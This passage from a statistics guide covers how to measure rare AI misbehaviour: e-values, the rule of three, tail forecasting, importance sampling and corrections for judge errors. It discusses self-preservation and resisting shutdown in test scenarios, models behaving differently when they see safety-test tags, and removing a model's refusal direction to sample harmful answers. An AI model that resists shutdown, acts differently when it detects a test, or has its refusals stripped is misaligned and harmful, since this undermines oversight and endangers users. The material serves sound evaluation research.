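Both corrections missed about half of the real effects, which matters when a real effect is a hazard. Holm's method suits a published claim that would do damage if wrong, such as a claim that a training method makes models deceptive. For a first screen, Benjamini-Hochberg is usually better, provided the tests are independent or positively related. If the company will retest every hit on new data, it can reasonably screen without a correction.

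### The *evalci* reanalysis

The developer of *evalci*, the software library introduced earlier, applied Holm's method to a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. The scores ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons, so the correction covered all 36, although the question was only whether each model differed from the next one in the ranking. Three of those eight gaps were not significant:

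- GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B, by 1.3 points
- Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B, by 1.0 points
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o, by 0.8 points

Without the correction, each of the three gaps would have counted as significant, with p-values between 0.017 and 0.029 on a normal approximation. After correction, all three had a p-value of 0.065, so none was significant. The corrected values are identical because Holm's method never gives a comparison a lower corrected p-value than one whose uncorrected p-value was smaller.

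The result is close enough that a better test might reverse it. The models' answers to each question weren't public, so the reanalysis reconstructed each model's results from its total score and used an unpaired test. A paired test would probably be more powerful, so three is best read as an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps.

### When partial pooling is enough

A correction controls which findings an evaluator reports, but the reported effects still tend to be too large because overestimates are more likely to pass the threshold. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 medical trials in which the 95% intervals around moderately significant results contained the true effect only about 90% of the time.

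Partial pooling in a hierarchical model pulls extreme estimates towards the average. It suits many versions of the same question, such as which of the 20 scenarios provoke version A. If every scenario had a true rate of 3%, there would be an even chance that at least one showed two or more cases in ten runs, an observed rate of at least 20%. A hierarchical model would pull that estimate most of the way back towards the average. A separate correction for multiple comparisons is then often unnecessary, as long as it is reasonable to assume that the scenarios' true rates come from a common distribution.

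Pooling is less suitable for 20 unrelated behaviours, because an evaluator can infer little about how often a model deletes logs from how often it lies. Pooling also doesn't guarantee a particular false-positive rate, so an evaluator who needs that guarantee should use a multiple-testing correction.

### Why stopping at significance breaks an ordinary test

An evaluator who checks the p-value after every batch and stops at the first one below 0.05 has many chances of a false positive. Successive checks share most of their data, so the overall chance of a false positive grows more slowly than it would over independent tests, but it keeps growing. Patra and Jha simulated trials of a treatment with no effect, checking after every 10 participants per group. By the tenth check, 19.5% of the trials had produced a p-value below 0.05, and by the hundredth, 37.6% had, compared with 5.1% that were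 significant in a single test at the end.

Confidence intervals have the same weakness, since their coverage holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on why the evaluator stopped, but stopping whenever the posterior looks convincing can still cause too many false alarms under some priors.

Stopping early can also make an evaluator miss a hazard, because a rare behaviour may not have occurred by the time the estimate looks stable. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a Bayesian method for ending language model tests early. To reduce the risk of missing rare behaviours, its software by default treats the credible interval as five times its real width when the estimated rate is below 1%, so testing continues longer.

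One solution is to plan the checks. A study with one check halfway through can keep its overall false-positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.005 at that check and below about 0.048 at the end. These thresholds don't account for additional, unplanned checks.

### E-values as the winnings of a bet

E-values allow any number of checks, planned or not. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis, in a game that makes no profit on average if the hypothesis is true. The e-value is the bettor's current wealth. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts (Ville's inequality). An evaluator who rejects the hypothesis when the e-value reaches 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, whenever they check or stop.

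Suppose the company wants to test the hypothesis that version A's rate is at most 1%, and bets that it is 5%. Each run multiplies the e-value by the probability of its outcome at 5%, divided by the probability at 1%:

- A case of misbehaviour multiplies it by $0.05/0.01 = 5$.
- A clean run multiplies it by $0.95/0.99 \approx 0.96$.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is $0.01 \times 5 + 0.99 \times 0.96 \approx 1$, so the game is fair. At lower rates, the bettor loses money on average. Version A had 6 cases and 194 clean runs, which gives

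$$5^6 \times \left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{194} \approx 15{,}625 \times 0.000335 \approx 5.2$$

The final e-value is well short of 20. The company can simply continue the test and keep multiplying, which an ordinary test wouldn't allow.

This freedom reduces statistical power. An ordinary exact test planned for 200 runs would have rejected the hypothesis, with a p-value of 0.016. At run 200, that test needs six cases to reject and the e-value needs seven. The gap was wider in Patra and Jha's simulations of a small real effect, where their e-values had detected the effect in 21% of trials by 200 participants per group, compared with 52% for a test planned for that sample size.

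The choice of bet also affects how quickly evidence builds up. This e-value typically grows by about 4% per run if the true rate is 5%, but by less than 1% if the true rate is 3%. A bet on 3% would have given version A an e-value of 13.9, the highest that any single fixed bet could have reached, but the evaluator has to choose the bet before seeing the outcomes.

Reversing the bet tests whether a model is safe enough. If the hypothesis being tested is that the rate is at least 5%, each clean run multiplies the e-value by 1.04 and each run with misbehaviour divides it by 5. Version C, which never misbehaved, would have reached an e-value of 20 after 73 runs, while an ordinary fixed-size test would have needed 59.

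*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that this kind of test is equivalent to Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test without the lower boundary, at which the evaluator accepts the hypothesis. Keeping both boundaries can save runs. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), checking whether an agent still passes 90% of its tasks takes about 109 runs with a fixed-sample test and an average of about 52 with Wald's test if the agent hasn't changed. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns that the error guarantee of such a test doesn't cover a team that watches a dashboard and stops when the pass rate looks good.

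Evaluators who want a range of plausible rates rather than a yes-or-no answer can use a confidence sequence. The range includes every candidate rate against which the bet has not yet reached 20. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built such sequences for question sets and tried several ways of using earlier results to choose the next question. Choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than these adaptive rules.

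### How shared scenarios make the bet unfair

The bet against "the rate is at most 1%" assumes that, if the hypothesis is true, each run has at most a 1% chance of misbehaviour given everything observed before it. This holds when every run uses a new scenario drawn at random, but not when scenarios are repeated.

Suppose one scenario in 50 provokes misbehaviour 40% of the time and the rest never do. The population rate is 0.8%, so the hypothesis is true. But once a scenario has produced a case, its next run has a 40% chance of producing another, so the odds are far too favourable to the bettor. If the company drew 20 such scenarios and ran each ten times in turn, the e-value would reach 20 in more than 15% of experiments instead of at most 5%. The order of the scenarios matters too. Version A's final e-value is 5.2 in any order, but if the company had started with the worst scenario, the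 e-value would have been about 490 after ten runs.

To make the bet fair again, the company can treat each scenario as one round. If a share $y$ of a scenario's runs show misbehaviour, the company multiplies the e-value by $1 + 4.04\,(y - 0.01)$. For a single run, this gives the same factors of 5 and 0.96 as before. Version A's two bad scenarios give factors of 2.58 and 1.77, and the 18 clean ones give 0.96 each, so the final e-value is only 2.2.

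Repeated runs don't cause this problem if the company instead tests the hypothesis that no scenario has a rate above 1%. Under that hypothesis, every run has at most a 1% chance of misbehaviour, whatever happened in earlier runs. The company can calculate an e-value for each of the 20 scenarios and average them. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that an average of e-values is itself a valid e-value, even if they are dependent, so no correction for multiple tests is needed. Version A's worst scenario has an e-value of 488, the other bad one has 18, and each clean one has 0.66. The average is 25.9, which is above the threshold of 20. The company can therefore conclude that at least one scenario has a rate above 1%, but not yet that the population average does.

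Separate guarantees for several groups of scenarios make the overall estimate less precise. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, compared a single interval for the overall average with one built from separate intervals for each group. In a simplified case with $J$ equally important groups, the second was at least $\sqrt{J}$ times as wide as the first, or at least 2.2 times as wide with five families of prompts.

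### Circular analysis and how to avoid it

An evaluator can also create a false effect before the main experiment begins, through the circular analysis that Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 wordings of a scenario in which the AI faces replacement, and each produces the behaviour of interest at a true rate of 10%. The evaluator runs each wording ten times and keeps the one with the highest observed rate, which will be about 30% on average. The evaluator then removes the threat, and the rate in new runs falls to around 10%. This fall is not evidence of self-preservation, because it would also have occurred if the evaluator had changed only the date in the scenario, or nothing at all.

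The evaluator can fix this form of circular analysis by discarding the runs used for tuning and collecting new runs of the chosen wording, with and without the threat.

Fresh data are not enough if the wordings' true rates differ. The evaluator chose a wording that works well with the threat present, and another might have worked better without it. Removing the threat, or any other detail present during tuning, will therefore tend to lower the chosen wording's true rate. That drop is better evidence of how the evaluator chose the wording than of how threats affect the model in general.

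Randomised tuning, which Järviniemi and colleagues used, deals with this second problem. They aimed for changes that raised the average rate across random combinations of features, so the tuning didn't favour scenarios with a threat over those without one.

Preregistration, or publicly recording the plan before collecting data, limits how freely evaluators can choose an analysis that gives a striking result. The plan should fix the target quantity, the main comparisons, the number of runs or the stopping rule, the judge's instructions, and any correction for multiple tests. Patra and Jha cite a study of psychology articles in which 96% of standard articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of articles that journals had accepted based on a plan. The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses, so selective reporting might not explain the whole gap.

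Evaluators can still explore data outside the plan if they label the results as exploratory. Järviniemi and colleagues did this when they examined how the name of the tag that marks a model's reasoning affects its behaviour. They tested eight tags on four groups of models, and only a couple of the 32 effects were clearly different from zero. One was for a tag common in published safety tests, and they took this as evidence that models have learned to act differently when they see it. But with 32 effects, one or two would look clear by chance. Researchers had suspected this tag beforehand, which makes the finding more credible, but it still needs to be confirmed in a new test.

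### What adaptive auditing allows

An auditor looking for failures can't always follow a fixed plan, because each result affects where to look next. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) used e-values to work out what an audit can establish when the auditor may choose every test case based on earlier results and stop at any time.

The audit tests two hypotheses. The first is that the system meets a set standard in every group of situations that makes up at least some share of use, such as 5%. The auditor bets against whichever group looks weakest, and an e-value of 20 is evidence that at least one group falls below the standard. The second hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will reach a failing group within a set number of observations and keep sampling from failing groups after that. Rejecting it means the system has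 passed this particular audit. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so testing both doesn't raise the overall error rate.

It can take few answers to show that a system fails a requirement. Zhou and colleagues simulated audits of a system that was weak in chemistry, using 448 science questions and a required accuracy of 85%. An auditor who already knew about the weakness needed about 15 to 25 answers to show it. Auditors who had to find the weakness from earlier results needed more answers, but detected it much more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans.

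Passing an audit takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably declare a pass before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still be about to find a failure. The budget in their main experiments was 40 observations, and evidence for a pass starts to accumulate only then. Under a standard of at most 1% misbehaviour, each clean run can multiply the e-value by at most $1/0.99$, so a pass would take at least 299 clean runs once evidence starts to accumulate.

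How much a pass shows also depends on the auditor's skill. In the simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a real weakness. A pass shows that the whole system is sound only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing group that exists. An adaptive audit can't estimate the average rate of misbehaviour, because the auditor seeks out hard cases. If the auditor writes the test cases instead of drawing them from real use, a failing group might make up much less than 5% of what users do.

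## Interpret zero or very few observed cases

Version C never misbehaved in 200 runs. That record can't rule out misbehaviour, but it does limit how high the rate could be.

### The rule of three

If runs are independent and each has probability $p$ of misbehaviour, the chance that all $n$ runs are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

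For version C, the bound is 1.5%. Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small rates $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p_U \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When none of n runs shows the behaviour, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate at about 3/n. This approximation is always slightly too high. For 20 runs it gives 15% instead of 13.9%, and by 200 runs the error is negligible.

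This bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which allows 2.5% at each end. After zero cases, its upper limit is about $3.7/n$, or 1.8% for version C. Either is valid if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the data. Wilson's formula is less suitable here because its one-sided limit for version C is 1.3%, and a true rate just above that would produce zero cases 6.8% of the time, more than the intended 5%.

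The same reasoning works for a handful of cases. When the rate is low, the number of cases roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = np$. The bound after one case is the rate at which one case or none would occur 5% of the time. Solving $e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) = 0.05$ gives $\lambda \approx 4.7$, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three. The corresponding numbers are 6.3 after two cases and 7.8 after three. Version B, with one case, has a bound of about 2.4%. This is close to C's bound of 1.5%, so the company has little reason to treat C as a different category of model from B.

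### Runs or scenarios

Version C's 200 runs came from only 20 scenarios. The 1.5% bound holds for the average rate on those 20 scenarios, even if their individual rates differ. For any given average, observing zero cases is most probable when every scenario has the same rate, so the formula, which assumes equal rates, already covers the worst case.

The bound is much weaker for the wider population of scenarios. If the 20 scenarios are a random sample, the evaluator has 20 clean observations, and the share of all scenarios that would produce a case in ten runs could be as high as 14%. If the version always misbehaved in those scenarios, its rate of misbehaviour across the population would also be 14%.

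| Question about version C | Clean observations | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate on these 20 scenarios | 200 runs | 1.5% |
| Population rate, if every scenario has the same rate | 200 runs | 1.5% |
| Population rate, if runs cluster as version A's did | about 61 effective runs | 4.8% |
| Population rate, with no assumption about clustering | 20 scenarios | 14% |
| Rate in one scenario chosen in advance | 10 runs | 26% |

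If we observe no cases, we can't estimate how strongly cases cluster. The third row therefore uses version A's design effect, which may not suit version C.

### From a bound to a million uses

If no cases are observed in a test and the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is 1.5%, there could be up to about 15,000 cases in a million uses. This assumes that the runs were independent and that conditions in use match those in the test. The actual number could be far lower, because the result is also consistent with a rate of one in a billion.

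Solving the formula for $n$ gives the number of clean independent runs needed for a lower bound.

| 95% upper bound on the rate | Clean runs needed | Expected cases in a million uses, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 1 |

Even 30,000 runs with no observed cases would not rule out a rate of 100 cases per million uses. Bounding the rate this tightly in the wider population would require a new scenario for each run.

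A plan that allows no failures can also reject good models. A model with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, has a 26% chance of producing at least one case in 30,000 runs. A plan for about 47,000 runs that allows one case gives the same 95% guarantee, and this model would pass it 92% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the plan in advance. Starting with 30,000 runs and extending the test to 47,000 only after seeing a case would wrongly pass a model at the 1-in-10,000 limit 7.6% of the time, rather than 5%. Whether the longer plan is worth the extra runs depends on how serious it would be to reject a good model or pass a bad one.

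*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) describes a method for estimating a reliable lower limit on the number of responses a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. If sampling stops before an unsafe response appears, the evaluator learns only that this number is at least the number of responses sampled. Statisticians call such data censored, and fitting an ordinary regression to them can give biased estimates.

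### How the prior drives the Bayesian answer

With no cases in $n$ runs, a Beta($a,b$) prior gives a posterior mean of $a/(a+b+n)$. The numerator comes entirely from the prior, so version C's estimate under the Jeffreys prior is about half the one under the uniform prior.

| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% upper limit | Probability that the rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.50% | 1.5% | 13% |
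| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.25% | 0.95% | 4.5% |
| Predecessor with 1 case in 50 runs, Beta(2, 50) | 0.79% | 1.9% | 28% |
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 9999) | 0.01% | 0.03% | practically zero |

The first three priors gave nearly the same estimate when version A had six cases in 200 runs, but here their estimates differ by a factor of three. The optimistic prior, which has a mean rate of 1 in 10,000, gives an upper limit of 0.03% both before and after the test, so an evaluator who reports that limit is reporting the prior rather than what the test found.

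A prior that allows for the behaviour being impossible has an even stronger effect. Suppose an evaluator gives a 50% chance to a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other 50% evenly over all rates. Getting 200 clean runs out of 200 is certain if the rate is zero, and has an average probability of 1/201 otherwise. After seeing that result, the evaluator would be 99.5% sure that version C can never misbehave. An evaluator who initially gave a rate of zero only a 10% chance would still end up 96% sure. Such a prior is hard to defend for a language model that picks tokens at random, because almost any text has some probability.

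The uniform prior gives practically the same upper limit as the rule of three, which makes it a reasonable default.

### Forecast the worst queries

A count of zero discards information. One refused request may have had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a harmful answer and another a 1-in-a-billion chance, but both count as clean. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use those underlying chances to forecast failures that the test itself didn't produce. They call the probability that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method has five steps:

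1. Draw a set of test queries, usually 100 to 1,000, from the same source as the deployment queries.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability $p$.
3. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of $S(\psi)$, the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
5. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of deployment queries, and convert the score there back to a probability.

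The line and the resulting forecast are

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad \psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

where $a$ is negative and $Q(n)$ is the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries.

The straight line is based on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that these scores follow the Gumbel type, whose upper tail falls exponentially and so becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They expect this type by analogy with how a language model's errors shrink as training grows, but the support for it is mainly empirical.

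Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecasts are $10^{-2.7}$ (0.2%) for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1.8}$ (1.7%) for 100,000.

The main experiments covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. A second set tested whether any of 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned option, such as resisting shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for $-\ln p$. The table shows the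 average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous substances: chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
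| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The log-normal fit does worse because ordinary queries determine its shape, and a normal distribution's tail falls faster than an exponential distribution's. The log-normal fit underestimated the highest elicitation probability for dangerous substances 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

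An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Since 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by far more. The line is fitted to only ten queries, so it is sensitive to which queries were in the test, and the method gives no interval around its forecast. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the Gumbel method's error by 0.68 orders of magnitude and the log-normal's by only 0.08.

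Most of the dangerous-substance results also rely on a proxy, the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a deployment query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

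The company can't apply the method to version C's existing results. Every scenario has an observed rate of zero, which gives no usable score, and the top ten of 20 scenarios are half the sample, too many to represent its tail. The company would need hundreds of scenarios and a way to measure very small probabilities in each.

### Estimate small probabilities by importance sampling

Measuring a small probability by plain repetition is expensive. The relative standard error of an estimated rate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an error of 10% takes $100/p$ runs, or a million runs for a rate of 1 in 10,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered, unsafe version of the model and then correct for the alteration:

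$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $k$ answers from the unsafe version, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge finds it harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction weights each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, so 500 samples from it would probably contain none. Suppose also that the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and that it makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe version would be harmful, so the estimate would be about $250 \times 0.0002/500 = 0.0001$, or 1 in 10,000.

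Angell and colleagues built the unsafe version by partly removing the pattern associated with refusing from the model's internal activations. They kept this version close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities and switching back to the original after the first part of an answer. They chose the strength of each adjustment using a trial on 10% of the queries.

In tests of five open-weight models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, importance sampling came close to the reference values from 10,000 plain samples per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts on two of the models, and it reduced the number of samples more where the behaviour was rarer.

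A single attempt can miss harmful answers that appear in repeated plain sampling. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most probable token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random samples per request. Errors by the automated judge may explain part of that rise, since a false-positive rate of just 1 in 10,000 would by itself wrongly flag 63% of requests over that many samples.

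The smallest possible nonzero reference rate is one case in 10,000 samples, and Angell and colleagues left out requests with no cases. The comparison therefore cannot confirm their far lower estimates, such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$.

### When the estimator misses a route

Importance sampling is correct on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the real model can, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the real model reaches a harmful answer by one route with probability 0.00001 and by another with probability 0.00009, for a total of 1 in 10,000. The unsafe version takes the first route half the time but the second only once in 100,000 attempts. With 500 samples, there is a 99.5% chance that the evaluator sees only the first route and estimates the rate at about 1 in 100,000, ten times too low. The harmful answers in the sample all have similar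 weights, so the standard error looks small. In the other 0.5% of experiments, one answer from the second route has a weight of 9 and raises the estimate to about 180 times the true rate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage and warn that the observed weights can't rule it out. Their method retrains the model to make the event more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested it on events as rare as $10^{-9}$, which plain sampling would need about $10^{11}$ runs to measure to within 10%. They mostly used simple events, such as whether a particular token appears in the output, so that they would have reliable reference values. For the rarest of these single-token events, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. This shows that such low rates can be measured,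 but a harmful plan is much harder to define and search for than a token.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which draws every token from the original model. The software pauses partway through generating a batch of answers, copies those that seem to be heading towards the event, and drops some of the rest. It adjusts the answers' weights so that the estimate remains correct on average. A poor signal for choosing which answers to copy makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

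Nazeri and colleagues instead search for harmful answers and add up their exact probabilities. This sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the true rate for the given prompt and judge. The method can prove that a model is too risky, but it can't prove that a model is safe because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

If any of these searches gives an estimate of exactly zero, the search may simply have failed. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the choice of method also depends on which errors matter more. One of their methods was usually more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily.

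### When deployment queries differ from test queries

The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. An evaluator who knows how the mix has changed can easily correct for it. If risky queries are ten times as common in deployment as in the test, 10,000 deployment queries contain as many risky ones as 100,000 test queries, and the forecast in the example above rises from 0.2% to 1.7%. The correction fails if the evaluator doesn't know the new mix or if the test contained no risky queries.

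Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. Plain sampling on a subset of 100 requests supports the general pattern. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 samples to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings. A test with one wording per request could therefore miss most of the tail risk.

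Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries. If a share $F(\tau)$ of queries have an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. Their predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because they split 7,725 reworded requests at random, which put rewordings of nearly every request in both the evaluation set and the deployment set. Jones and colleagues likewise studied only changes in the number of queries, by a factor of at most 1,000. Neither study shows how the forecasts perform on new kinds of requests or against attackers who adapt to the model.

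The extrapolation can also fail when the distribution stays the same, if a rare kind of query behaves differently from the rest. Suppose one query in 20,000 contains an unusual phrase that switches off the model's refusals and gives a 50% chance of a harmful answer. A test with 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no such query. The top ten scores then all come from ordinary queries and contain no information about the phrase. The line through them may fit perfectly and forecast a worst case of 1.7% among 100,000 queries. But about five of those 100,000 queries would contain the phrase, so the worst case would almost certainly be 50%. By the rule of three, finding no such triggers in 1,000 queries shows only that they occur in at most 0.3% of queries. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 queries without a trigger.

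The company can test for this weakness by leaving out one kind of scenario at a time, forecasting from the rest and checking the forecast against the scenarios left out. A large error would show that the tail depends on the kind of scenario. A good result would support the forecast only for scenarios similar to those tested. The company can also search directly for prompts that cause failures, though Jones and colleagues note that such searches can find cases too rare to occur in practice and miss others. After release, it can update the forecast with real queries, which would reveal a change in the mix of queries sooner than waiting for the first serious failure would.

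## Correct for errors that more runs do not remove

The intervals in the earlier sections narrow as an evaluator adds runs and scenarios, but they narrow around whatever the experiment actually measures. If that differs from the rate the evaluator wants to know, the difference is systematic error, or bias, and it stays the same size however large the experiment. The expected squared error of an estimate has two parts:

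$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

More runs reduce variance but not bias. Suppose version A's true rate is 1.1% and the judge's mistakes raise the observed rate to 3%. With 20,000 independent runs, Wilson's interval would be 2.8% to 3.2%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate. The analyst's scoring rules and differences between the test and real use can also cause bias.

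### Correct for a mistaken judge

A judge can miss real misbehaviour or flag a clean run. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the probability that it flags a run in which the model misbehaved. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the probability that it passes a clean run. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge flags a share $p$ of all runs:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

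$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Version A's flagged rate of 3% then implies a true rate of $0.01/0.88$, or about 1.1%. At that rate, 200 runs contain about two real cases and 198 clean runs. The judge wrongly flags about four of the clean runs, so most of version A's six flags are probably false.

When a behaviour is rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity because nearly every run is clean. A sensitivity of 70% would raise version A's corrected rate to just 1.5%. But a specificity of 99% would double the corrected rate to 2.2%, and a specificity of 97% would reduce it to zero.

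Version C's results suggest that the assumed specificity of 98% is too low, at least for C. A judge with that specificity would flag about four of 200 clean runs on average and would have only a 1.8% chance of flagging none, yet the actual judge flagged none of C's. If the specificity on version A's runs were 99.5%, A's corrected rate would be 2.8%. The company therefore needs to measure the judge's error rates.

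### Carry the judge's uncertainty into the interval

To measure those error rates, people label some runs that the judge has also scored. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty from this step in the final interval. With $n$ test runs, $m_0$ labelled clean runs and $m_1$ labelled cases of misbehaviour, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

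$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

The three terms in the numerator come from the test runs, the estimated specificity and the estimated sensitivity. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary observations to each count, much as Agresti and Coull do for a single rate. The table applies their method to version A's flagged rate of 3%, treating the runs as independent. The first row uses Wilson's interval.

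| Test runs | What the evaluator knows about the judge | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Assumes it is perfect | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| 200 | Knows its error rates exactly | 0% to 5.2% |
| 200 | 100 clean runs and 50 cases labelled | 0% to 5.8% |
| Unlimited | 100 clean runs and 50 cases labelled | 0% to 3.7% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 clean runs and 50 cases labelled | 0.03% to 2.1% |

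With 100 labelled clean runs, uncertainty about specificity adds more to the variance than the limited number of test runs does, so the company would gain more from labelling more clean runs than from running the agent again. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten runs of each type, then giving the remaining labels to whichever type adds more uncertainty.

Labelled cases of misbehaviour are harder to find when a model rarely misbehaves, but they can come from other tests. The correction remains valid when the proportion of bad runs changes, as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether misbehaviour occurred, not on which model wrote the text or what the scenario was about.

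*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that this assumption can fail badly. The paper measures judge quality as $q_0+q_1-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its quality was 0.38 for a Qwen model's answers and 0.09 for a Gemma model's. In this comparison, a correction that reused one model's labels for both could put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that excluded zero.

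The same problem could affect a comparison of versions A and B. Suppose both misbehave in 1% of runs, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of A's clean runs and none of B's, perhaps because A explains its actions less clearly. The flagged rates are then 2.9% and 0.9%. Applying A's error rates to both versions widens the false gap from 2 percentage points to 2.25, because the correction divides the gap by the judge's detection rate minus its false-flag rate (0.90 − 0.02). Labelling runs from each version to estimate the judge's error rates separately avoids this bias but costs more.

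### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption of stable error rates by measuring the judge's bias on a random sample of the runs under study. It has five steps:

1. The judge scores every run.
2. The evaluator draws some of the runs at random, and people label them without seeing the judge's scores.
3. For each labelled run, the evaluator subtracts the judge's score from the human label. The average of these differences estimates the judge's bias, with the sign reversed.
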